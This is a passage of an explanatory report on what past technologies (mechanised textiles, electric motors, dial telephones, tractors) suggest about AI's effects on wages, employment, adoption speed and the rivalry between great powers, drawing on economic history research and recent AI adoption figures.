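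This explanation also depends on rapid population growth. When Allen ran his model of the economy without it, there were fewer new workers to house and equip, and wages kept up with output. The same inventions would therefore have affected wages much less in a country with a stable population.

Estimates of how long the pause lasted, and of whether labour's share fell at all, depend partly on the wage index used. Crafts recalculated the growth in output per worker from Allen's sources as 39%, not 46%, and listed the main estimates of real wages. The last column of the table gives the result of the wage equation for each estimate, using the 39% figure and a starting labour share of a round 60%.

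| Estimate of real wages | Growth, 1780–1840 | Implied labour share in 1840 |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% | 48% |
| Allen | 18% | 51% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | 58% |
| Clark | 46.5% | 63% |

Much of the disagreement is about the cost of living. Gregory Clark's price index is the most favourable to workers. Allen accepts some of its components but argues that others are worse than the Feinstein components they replaced, and that an index combining the best of both is close to Feinstein's. He adds that real wage growth still pauses when measured with Clark's index, though the pause is milder.

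Crafts has a more basic objection, which holds even if Allen's wage figures are right. We should compare wages with the prices of what workers buy, such as bread, to measure living standards, but with the prices of everything the country produces to measure labour's share. The two measures diverged because British manufacturers were selling cotton cloth abroad at rapidly falling prices. On Crafts's figures, wages rose by about a fifth between 1780 and 1840 relative to the prices of what workers bought, but by 44% relative to the prices of what Britain produced. Output per worker rose by 38%, so labour's share went up slightly, from 56.8% to 59.2%. The share of profits also grew, mainly at the expense of landowners.

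Crafts concludes that wages rose slowly because productivity did. Steam power, for example, added almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830. He thinks it is misguided to treat the industrial revolution as a precedent for a traumatic shock to the whole labour market. This is a strong argument against using Engels' pause to predict that AI will shift national income from workers to owners. It is less reassuring about particular occupations, and Crafts himself calls the effect of mechanisation on some workers devastating.

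### When machines lower wages

David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the early 19th century, at first believed machinery would necessarily benefit workers. He changed his mind after seeing weavers' wages collapse, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026). The MIT piece summarises *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), a paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson on when automation raises or lowers wages.

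A machine affects workers in several ways at once. It displaces people from the tasks it takes over, as the jenny displaced spinners. It also lowers the price of the product, so customers buy more and employers need more people for the remaining tasks, as cheap yarn increased the demand for weavers. Over a longer period, growth and new methods create tasks that nobody did before. Crafts reports estimates that the lower middle class, which included many of the people in such new work, grew from 8.6% of families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846.

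A simplified version of a model by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo shows when displacement outweighs the other effects. Suppose the economy consists of 100 tasks, each accounting for 1% of spending. People do 60 of them and machines do the rest, so labour's share is 60%. If machines take over six of those 60 tasks, labour's share falls to 54%. By the wage equation, the average wage then falls unless output per worker rises by more than 11%, since 60/54 is about 1.11.

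Whether output rises that much depends on how much better the machines are than the people they replace. If they do the six tasks for 5% less, they save only about 0.3% of the economy's costs, which is far too little. Displacement therefore tends to dominate when a machine is just good enough to replace people. A machine that makes something much cheaper is more likely to raise wages elsewhere. New tasks for people also help by raising labour's share again.

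Acemoglu and Johnson hold that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks that make an additional worker more valuable, or with enough hiring in complementary sectors, whose products or services people need more of when the automated product gets cheaper. They add that wages are unlikely to rise if workers cannot push for a share of the gains. British law banned trade unions until 1824, and few workers could vote. The factories that replaced cottage work were often unhealthy, with close surveillance and little autonomy, so even people who kept a job could be worse off in ways that wage figures don't measure.

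This account and Allen's imply different paths to recovery. If a shortage of capital held wages down, high profits would finance the investment that ended the shortage, and wages would recover without much help. If the cause was a lack of new work for people, recovery depended on what inventors and employers did next, and on whether workers had any influence over it. Both causes may have operated together, and they are hard to separate using national averages.

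### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

Workers sometimes responded with violence. Between 1811 and 1816 the Luddites, who claimed to follow a mythical leader called Ned Ludd, broke knitting frames in the Midlands, and shearing frames and power looms further north. Many of them did not object to machinery itself. The stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire had worked on frames for generations, and they mainly attacked employers who used them to make shoddy goods or who cut wages. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January.

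The larger uprising was in the countryside. Threshing separates grain from its husks. Men did it by hand in barns through the winter, when farms had little other work, and it had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and women and boys could operate it. In the Captain Swing riots, which began in August 1830, labourers burned barns and ricks and attacked the machines. The riots included more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

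Contemporaries also blamed the riots on a poor harvest, the loss of common land and news of revolution in France. To isolate the effect of the machines, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched nearly 119,000 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them, such as notices of farms for sale, and added machines recorded in agricultural surveys. Among the 9,674 parishes they compared, riots broke out in 26.1% of those with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

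This difference alone does not show that machines caused riots, since farmers might have avoided buying them where labourers were already angry, or bought them in places prone to unrest for other reasons. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers tended to grow on lighter soils, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines. Heavy soil had no detectable relationship with unrest before 1830. If it affected the riots only through the machines, the comparison shows the machines' effect on the riots.

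By this method, each additional machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots, compared with about 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger figure can't be literally true of each recorded machine, because the roughly 600 machines in the records would then account for some 3,800 riots, more than took place. But most machines never appeared in a newspaper. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a thresher, only 36 had one advertised, so each recorded machine probably represents several others. The bad harvest may also have hit wheat-growing parishes harder, in which case some of the effect would be due to the weather. The evidence that threshing machines contributed to the riots is good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

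The riots were less closely tied to machines where labourers could find other work nearby. Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes by their distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres, and the association between machines and riots was a third as strong in the nearer half as in the farther half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which poor families had once kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive, because the soil method does not work well in the smaller groups. Still, the pattern fits the weavers' experience that machines do most harm to people who have no good alternative to the work they lose.

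### What the machines imply for AI and employment

Cheap machine-made goods hurt the people who had made them by hand, but people at the next stage of production prospered until machines could do their work too. Because someone usually has to check what AI agents produce, many occupations may resemble weaving in the 1790s more than in the 1830s. If AI lowers the cost of drafting code, for example, experienced programmers who can review it may become more valuable. That would not mean they would still prosper once agents could review code reliably, just as high wages in 1805 did not mean that weavers were safe.

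Recent experience gives little reason to expect that displaced workers will easily find equally good work. The MIT Stone Center reports that automation since 1980 has lowered the real wages of the workers it affected and warns that AI could also worsen jobs through surveillance.

Several differences make the British experience an imperfect guide. More than 60 years passed between Arkwright's patent of 1769 and power looms weaving half of Britain's cotton cloth. AI could spread much faster, although employers still need time to reorganise work around it. A weaver's son might become a clerk in a growing town because no machine could do a clerk's job. AI may be able to do many new tasks almost as soon as they appear, which would weaken the process that eventually raised wages in the 19th century. But workers in rich countries now have votes, legal unions and unemployment insurance. Their populations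 also grow much more slowly than Britain's did, which removes one of the causes of Allen's pause.

If the precedent holds, demand for workers should fall in occupations where AI does most of the tasks without supervision, and rise where people do complementary work that AI makes more valuable. Demand should fall furthest for people whose skills are of little use elsewhere. The weavers will have been a poor guide if, after years of heavy AI use, employment and pay in the most exposed occupations keep pace with those in similar but less exposed ones. This time the sign may be reduced hiring, which would affect young people first, rather than lower pay. Manufacturers could lower a weaver's piece rate from one week to the next, but modern employers seldom cut the pay of existing staff and find it easier to stop hiring.

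The best-known evidence of this comes from US payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Their August 2026 update found that employment of these young workers was 19% behind that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement. The gap could arise entirely from slower hiring, so it does not mean that 19% of the young workers lost their jobs. For example, the gap would be 19% if their employment fell by 11% while their peers' employment grew by 10%.

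Other things changed at about the same time. US interest rates rose sharply in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic began to shrink. A change in US tax rules also made software developers more expensive to employ. In 2025, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to account for such explanations by comparing occupations within the same company and leaving out technology firms, and the gap remained. These checks rule out the possibility that exposed workers just happened to be in struggling companies, but not that employers under financial pressure cut junior office jobs first, whether or not AI could do the work.

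Two further results from 2025 are relevant to the comparison with the weavers. The adjustment was mainly in employment rather than pay, and employment of young workers fell where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, but not where they mostly used it to assist their own work. The displacement account predicts the second pattern, which interest rates alone would not obviously produce. If borrowing costs were the main cause, the gap should close as those costs fall, including in occupations where AI use keeps growing.

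## Electric motors, telephone exchanges and tractors, 1880–1960

A power loom did a weaver's work, so it saved money as soon as it ran fast enough. An electric motor only replaced a steam engine, and for about three decades American manufacturers gained little from it beyond a smaller coal bill. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous when economists were puzzled that productivity was growing slowly while computers spread. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he argued that electricity had gone through the same phase, and that the large gains came only when manufacturers redesigned their factories around it.

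### How factories changed from shafts to separate motors

In 1880 a typical factory ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts ran from the shafts down to the machines (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

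Manufacturers began using electric motors around 1883, but at first they mostly attached them to the old drive shafts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now get its power from a dam some distance away, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

In the 1890s some owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. They could switch off idle groups, and typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. However, fuel usually made up only 0.5 to 3% of a product's cost, so this saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

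The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Without shafts overhead, managers could place machines in the order materials passed through them, install cranes anywhere in the building and rearrange one department while the others kept working. Manufacturers often reported 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. The head of a locomotive works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

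Engineers knew about these benefits by 1901, but most factories took another two decades to change. David argues that owners delayed because their old factories still worked. To get the full benefit of unit drive, an owner had to replace a serviceable building along with its machinery, which was seldom profitable. Adding a few motors to the old layout was cheap but achieved little. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that electricity from power companies became much cheaper only after 1914–17. In the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plants and could design them for electric motors from the start.

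The table combines Devine's figures with David and Wright's estimate of the electric share in 1919.

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Manufacturing output per hour rose by 12% in the decade to 1919 and by 72% in the next. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but grew by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause rather than a series of unrelated inventions.

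Electricity was probably not the only common cause. The First World War cut off mass immigration from Europe, and Congress then restricted it by law. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers another reason to reorganise, to keep experienced workers and to use their time better. David and Wright think high wages and electrification reinforced each other, so electric motors alone would have produced a smaller surge in the 1920s.

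### Telephone operators

Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first use to ordinary use, can be slow across a country but sudden for the people it affects. Until the late 1910s, nearly all American callers relied on an operator, who connected them by plugging wires into a switchboard. An exchange with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, or almost 50 million for 10,000 subscribers, so the work became more complicated as the network grew. Dial telephones let callers operate the exchange's switches themselves. AT&T, which ran most of the network, began to recommend them for large cities in 1917. Dial service reached 32% of the company's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but AT&T did not finish the conversion until 1978, even though each exchange took only a few minutes to switch over.

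Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the uneven timing of the change to automatic exchanges to measure what happened to the operators. They dated the changes from company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Their main sample was 2,845 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, where the whole city usually changed at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had changed. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not change until March 1939.

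Feigenbaum and Gross compared the change in employment in cities that had introduced dialling with the change over the same years in cities that had not. A national trend, such as the growth of office work, affects both groups and so cancels out. Larger cities tended to introduce dialling earlier, so Feigenbaum and Gross also adjusted for population. They found little sign that employment had moved differently in the two groups beforehand, which makes it more likely that dialling caused the later differences.

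Most telephone operators were young, white, American-born women. In 1920, about 4% of employed women in this group were operators. After a city introduced dialling, the number of young operators fell by 50 to 80%.

Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 women who were already operators from one census to the next, using family trees on the genealogy site FamilySearch because many of the women changed their names when they married. They compared the operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators from cities that had introduced dialling were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a reduction of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job than they would otherwise have been. Those who still worked had moved, on average, into occupations that paid 5% less,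 while comparable operators elsewhere had moved into occupations that paid 8% more. The pay figures use the typical pay of each occupation in 1940, because earlier censuses did not record individual wages.

Women who reached working age after the change did better. The share of all young women who were operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with a job was effectively unchanged, rising by 0.03 points. More became typists, secretaries or restaurant workers. The youngest were the most likely to work in restaurants, which paid less than the telephone company.

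The estimate for these later entrants is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.43 points and a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. This range includes the possibility that none of the lost operator jobs was replaced. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no clear fall in wages, but they could not rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

They think later entrants found work because employers created new uses for their labor. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when fewer employers wanted to hire young women.

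These women, like a weaver's son who became a clerk, found work that the new machines could not do. AI may leave fewer such jobs. The pattern of losses may also differ, since US payroll data on AI so far show young workers falling behind while older ones keep their jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross write that AI could affect a larger share of employment, but that few occupations today are likely to disappear as abruptly as local telephone operating did.

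### Workers and horses

The economist Wassily Leontief used farm horses to describe a worse outcome, in which displaced workers find no new tasks. In *National Perspective* (1983), he predicted that people would stop being the most important factor of production, as horses had in farming when tractors arrived. US Department of Agriculture counts show how completely farmers replaced their horses.

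| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors on US farms |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 26.5 million | 25,000 |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 0.9 million |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 1.6 million |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 3.4 million |
| 1960 | 3.1 million | 4.7 million |

The number of horses and mules fell by 45% between 1915 and 1940, and by 79% between 1940 and 1960. Early tractors could pull a plough but could not easily weed between rows of growing maize or cotton. Farmers who kept horses for weeding had to feed them all year, so they had reason to use them for other jobs too. From the 1920s, manufacturers sold tractors that could also work between the rows. Farmers with these tractors no longer needed horses, whose work was now worth less than their feed and care even though they were as strong as ever.

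In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee pointed out that people, unlike horses, can own capital and vote. If a larger part of national income goes to the owners of machines, people who hold shares can live partly on the profits, and voters can demand that governments tax those profits and distribute the money. Leontief himself favoured shorter working hours and income support. People can also learn new tasks, as the women who became secretaries did.

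This last point depends on how capable AI becomes. If AI takes over most office work but people remain better at nursing, building repairs and other work that requires hands or personal contact, displaced workers can move into those jobs, though their arrival may lower wages there. The argument is much weaker if AI systems and robots can do almost any task, including newly created ones, for less than a person needs to live on. An employer who can buy an hour's work from a machine for $2 has little reason to pay a person more for the same result. People would then earn a living mainly from work that customers want a human to do, such as performing or caring for children. Today's agents are far from this level, because they still fail at much work that calls for judgment.

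Beyond that point, people would depend mainly on property and votes. The Federal Reserve estimates that the poorer half of American households own only about 2.5% of household wealth, so most of them could not live on what they own. Votes protect more people, but Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes and labour, and would have less reason to listen if machines supplied both. People could still vote, but they could no longer put pressure on a government by going on strike. The most reassuring version of the reply therefore requires people to secure a share of the income from AI while employers still need their work.

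### Does slow adoption leave time to adapt?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think there will be time to adapt. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. The paper distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use them, and reorganising work to benefit from them. A new model can improve the methods overnight, but the later stages depend on how fast people and organisations can change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect those stages to take decades, and they cite factory electrification as a precedent.

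Their argument holds even if managers are neither slow nor timid, because many important uses of AI can cause serious harm and organisations have good reason to test them carefully. The US company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in an independent evaluation at a hospital it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. Hospitals could have discovered this only by comparing its warnings with what happened to real patients, and a more powerful computer would not have shortened the wait for those outcomes.

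Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI's test results exaggerate its usefulness at work. Passing the bar exam does not show that a model can advise a client, find out what the client has left out or take responsibility for a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more people to specify what AI should do and check the results as companies automate routine work. A survey they cite found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are two years old, but they illustrate that many people can try a tool without relying on it for much of their work.

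Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already given a reason to expect faster change in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted "drop-in remote workers", AI agents that would use the same computers, documents and messages as human colleagues. Companies could add them as they would a new employee, without redesigning their work. He thought companies might get limited value from earlier models because fitting them into existing work takes effort, and that the economic effect would jump once agents could be used without that effort.

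Factory costs provide some support for Aschenbrenner. Attaching a motor to an old shaft saved less than 1% of costs because power was already cheap. Wages are a much larger expense. If salaries make up 60% of a law firm's costs and AI agents take over a fifth of the work, the firm could save up to 12% without reorganising, before paying for the agents and for checking their work. The incentive to adopt agents could therefore be much stronger than it was for electric motors. The saving depends largely on reliability, because an agent may save very little if a lawyer has to give every document full attention.

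Studies of tractors also suggest that slow adoption is not always due to slow organisations. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri showed that improvements in tractors and changes in farm wages could explain when farmers adopted them. In their model, farmers waited because early tractors were often not worth buying. If quality is also the main obstacle to using AI, adoption could accelerate quickly as models improve.

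Other critics point out that AI, unlike electricity, can help with its own adoption. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, whereas a motor could not redesign a factory floor. Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, add in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that many professionals started using chatbots without formal approval. Some of AI's effects also need hardly any diffusion. Even if hospitals and banks barely use AI agents, AI companies can use them to speed up their own research, as METR's investigation at Anthropic suggests they are doing.

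In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and several of their critics describe where they agree. They all accept that AI could remain a normal technology until it can do almost any mental work as well as people can, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They disagree mainly about when such systems will arrive and how much real-world experience the systems will need.

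A technology can take decades to spread and still leave some workers too little time to adapt. AT&T took some 60 years to convert its network, which let young women in towns that had not yet changed plan for other work. The slow pace was little help to a 30-year-old operator in Lawrence whose exchange changed in 1924. A government can use the average speed of adoption to estimate how long it has to reform schools or taxes, but workers also need to know when their own employer will change.

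### Use of AI in 2026

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in any part of their business. The share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, or about half a percentage point a month, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The electric share of factory power rose by about a quarter of a point a month at most between 1909 and 1919. The comparison is rough because the census figure counts firms, while the older one measures engine capacity. A firm counts as an AI user if one employee writes advertisements with a chatbot, whereas a factory had to buy motors to raise the electric share.

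ChatGPT's user numbers suggest much faster adoption. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, a little over three years after it released the product. But anyone who sends a single message in a week counts as a user. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, found that by mid-2025 some 700 million weekly users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. Roughly 73% of the messages had nothing to do with work. The study left out business subscriptions, so it understates professional use, but ChatGPT evidently owed most of its popularity to personal use.

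McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of respondents who reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has no obvious reason to understate the benefits.

AI use can grow faster than output because AI often speeds up only one step of a longer process. If a step takes a fraction *p* of the total time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole process takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* times as long as before. Suppose drafting takes 20% of the time needed to agree a contract, and an agent drafts five times faster. The whole process then takes 84% as long, because the two companies still have to read the draft, negotiate and sign. To save much more time, they would have to change how they negotiate, just as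 manufacturers had to move their machines.

Profits are also an imperfect measure of productive use. If all firms in an industry cut costs with AI, competition may force them to lower their prices, so customers receive most of the benefit. Employees may use the saved time to do better work or take a longer break, and neither shows up directly in the accounts. The McKinsey figure is therefore evidence that companies have found it hard to turn AI into profit, but it does not show that AI has failed to make anyone more productive.

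So far these figures fit both Narayanan and Kapoor's account and Aschenbrenner's, since he also expected companies to get limited value from early models. As agents become more reliable, the gains should appear gradually if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, and mainly in companies that have reorganised their work or started out with AI. If Aschenbrenner is right, companies that have changed little about how they work should also see their costs fall within a year or two of adopting a sufficiently good model.

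## Steam, electricity and the rise of great powers

How quickly a country adopts a new technology may help to decide how powerful it becomes. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that adoption matters more than invention. He therefore disagrees with the usual description of AI as a race between the United States and China to invent better models.

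### Leading industries and diffusion

Ding criticises the leading-industry theory. According to this theory, a new technology creates a fast-growing industry, and the country whose firms dominate it can charge foreigners high prices until they learn to compete. The profits pay for more research and a stronger military. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary that great powers have become dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A government that accepts this theory will support its best laboratories and try to stop foreigners from copying their work.

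According to Ding's diffusion theory, the advantage goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through most of its economy, even if another country invented it. He explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that nearly every industry could use such a technology. The amount an industry adds to national output is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by the rise in its productivity. An industry that makes up 3% of the economy and doubles its productivity adds about 3%. A technology that raises productivity by only 5%, but in industries that make up 80% of the economy, adds about 4%.

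The theories also imply different timing for growth. Monopoly profits are highest early, before foreigners catch up. Gains from diffusion take decades, as they did with electric motors in American factories. Historians can therefore test the theories by checking whether a rising power's growth came early and in a few industries, or later and in many.

### Ding's three cases

Ding compares the theories in three periods of rivalry.

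| Period | Leading industry and who dominated it | General-purpose technology and who spread it most widely | Economic leader by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1780–1840 | Cotton textiles: Britain | Mechanised production: Britain | Britain |
| About 1870–1914 | Chemicals: Germany | Machine tools and interchangeable parts: United States | United States |
| About 1960–2000 | Consumer electronics and memory chips: Japan | Computers: United States | United States |

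Britain's lead does little to show which theory is better, because both correctly predict it, but its timing favours Ding's. Cotton boomed in the late 18th century, but Crafts found that steam power added almost nothing to Britain's productivity growth before 1830. Ding attributes Britain's lead to the spread of machinery into many trades, which depended on a large number of competent mechanics. Many of them learned at work or at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes. France had excellent schools for elite engineers but fewer ways to train ordinary ones.

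The theories differ on the next period. By 1913 German firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and German universities led in chemistry, yet the United States became the most productive large economy. Ding attributes this to American manufacturers' wide use of machine tools, which cut metal parts precisely enough to be interchangeable. Makers of guns, sewing machines and bicycles needed similar tools, so an improvement for one industry soon helped the others. American colleges also trained large numbers of practical engineers. However, the United States also had abundant natural resources and a much bigger domestic market than Germany, and it is hard to tell how much these contributed to its lead.

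In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States because Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and memory chips. Instead, computers spread more widely in the United States, especially in services, and American productivity growth accelerated in the 1990s. Ding again emphasises training. American universities awarded about 2,400 bachelor's degrees in computing in 1971 and more than 40,000 in 1986, while Japanese companies taught much of their programming in-house. Across a larger group of countries, he also finds a link between software engineering training and computer use. Computer use could explain part of this link, since a country with more computers has more reason to train programmers.

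David Kang, another political scientist, gives a simpler explanation in the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). He argues that Japan had too few people to match the American economy, whereas China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American output per person to do so. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size. He adds that Japan reached about 85% of American output per person and 71% of total American output in the early 1990s, while China's total output is now only about 65% of America's.

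The two Japanese figures cannot have been calculated the same way. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85% of American output per person would have given it only about 43% of the total. The 71% probably reflects the strong yen of the time, which inflated the dollar value of Japanese output. Adjusted for local prices, China's economy is already larger than America's, whereas Japan's never was. Kang is therefore right that China is a more serious challenger than Japan was. But population doesn't explain why Japanese output per person stopped catching up, and Ding's theory at least offers a reason.

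### How electricity changed armies and navies

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) extends the theory to war. Around 1900, many people expected electricity to produce a decisive weapon. Richard Gatling, inventor of the Gatling gun, imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Nobody built one, but electricity improved many ordinary military tasks. Searchlights exposed night attacks on forts, electric circuits let one officer fire all of a ship's big guns together, and radio let admirals direct distant ships. Even experts failed to foresee much of this. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", but a decade later the British were using radio intelligence to track German submarines.

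Electricity also strengthened armies through the factories that supplied them. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and by the end of the war its factories were making 30,000 a year. Cheap electric power helped make this possible, although huge government orders mattered too.

The changes were slow because they required new skills and threatened people's authority. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it, partly because captains at sea did not want orders from land. Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the machine learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s.

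They also argue that armed forces depend on civilian industry to exploit a general-purpose technology. In 1904, Russia became the first country to jam enemy radio in battle, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent officers to study them. But it had no leading electrical companies and too few trained electricians. When Germany defeated Russia at Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could also listen to Russian marching orders, because the Russians lacked the training to encrypt them.

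Russia was poorer than Britain, and that alone might explain its weakness in electricity. Ding and Dafoe therefore compare submarines, which were new and important but had few other uses. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes were as good as foreign ones. This suggests that Russia could keep up in a single weapon but not in a technology that needed skilled people throughout the armed forces.

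The comparison is clever, but it rests on two countries and supports the claim about speed less strongly. The British fleet received radio in 1900 and used it widely by 1914. The first modern submarine entered service in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913. Naval radio therefore spread about as fast as the submarine. Electricity looks much slower only if we count from earlier discoveries or include later uses such as radar. The 2050s may be a reasonable guess for the full military effect of AI, but particular uses, such as breaking into an enemy's computers, could matter much sooner.

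### Objections to the diffusion theory

Ding has three main cases, and the outcome distinguishes between the theories in only two of them. The rival powers in those two cases also differed in size, resources and politics. With so few tests, Ding's theory may fit the past partly because its author already knew the results. Its forecast for AI is therefore more informative than another historical example would be.

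Drezner objects that we may recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. If renewable energy turns out to be more widely useful than AI, a government that reorganised its universities around AI will have trained the wrong people. Ding answers that researchers can look for early signs, such as the number of different fields whose patents mention a technology. This would help identify technologies that are already spreading, but a patent that mentions AI does not show that using AI has made anyone more productive.

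Diffusion is also hard to measure. On the related question of training, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify which institutions should work before he looks at the results. If we call a training system effective because the technology spread, the theory can never be proved wrong. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify the exact institutions, which ranged from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but maintains that they all widened the supply of engineers. That reply is only partly satisfactory, because a government has to choose between kinds of training before it knows which will succeed.

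A country with a large lead in AI might also act before its rivals can catch up, especially if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose the leader's models improve 1.9 times as fast as before, the rate METR estimated at Anthropic, while a rival's models improve at the old pace. A lead worth four months of progress at that pace would grow to almost 15 months' worth within a year. The lead would grow more slowly if the rival could copy the new models or use AI in its own research.

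Even a large lead in AI might not let one nuclear power defeat another. James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable, because nobody could test the plan in realistic conditions and the defender could use decoys or other means of delivery. This is somewhat reassuring for the United States and China, but much less so for countries without nuclear weapons. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that leaders' beliefs may matter more than what is technically possible. A government could attack a rival's AI programme because it wrongly feared that a breakthrough was near.

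### The United States and China

The leading-industry mechanism works only if AI companies can keep foreign competitors from offering a similar product for less. The diffusion mechanism requires AI to be useful in most industries, and each industry to have enough people who can adapt it. AI probably is useful in most industries, but the supply of people who can adapt it may matter less than it did for earlier technologies, since AI agents can do some of that work. That would reduce the advantage of a country with many engineers. Companies can also download an openly published model from abroad in hours, much faster than a Russian factory in 1914 could import an electrical transformer.

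If the leading-industry theory is right, the country with the best models should pull ahead within a few years, and most of its extra growth should come from the companies that sell AI, computer chips and cloud computing to the world. If Ding is right, the country that uses AI more productively should pull ahead, even if its models are some months behind. This may take decades, and most of the extra growth should come from ordinary industries such as retail and construction. Ding expects this country to be the United States, so an American lead would not by itself show which theory is correct. The theories would be easier to tell apart if American models stayed ahead while productivity across most industries rose faster in China.

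The evidence on whether a monopoly on AI models could last is mixed. Many of the strongest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, come from Chinese companies, so these models are a useful though imperfect guide to how far China is behind. Epoch AI measures their lag as the time since a closed model, which only its developer can copy, first achieved the same score. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the average lag since January at four months on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

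The lag is longer on some tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests, and suggests that the true lag could be almost twice what public tests show.

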